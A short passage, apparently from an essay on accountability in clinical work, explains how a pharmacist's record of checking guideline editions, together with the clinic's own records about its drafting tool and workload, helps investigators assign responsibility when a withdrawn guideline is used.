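A good record helps to tell these situations apart. Suppose the pharmacist approves a dose from a withdrawn guideline. If the pharmacist wrote "no later edition on the publisher's website" when the new edition had been there for months, they probably didn't look properly. If they wrote "relied on the clinic's list of current editions, dated January", and nobody had updated the list since, much of the responsibility lies with whoever was supposed to maintain it.

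The clinic would have to record its own decisions as well, including who chose the tool, who maintains the corpus and how many drafts each pharmacist had to approve that day. If it documents only the pharmacist's part, an investigator will find very little evidence about anyone else's.
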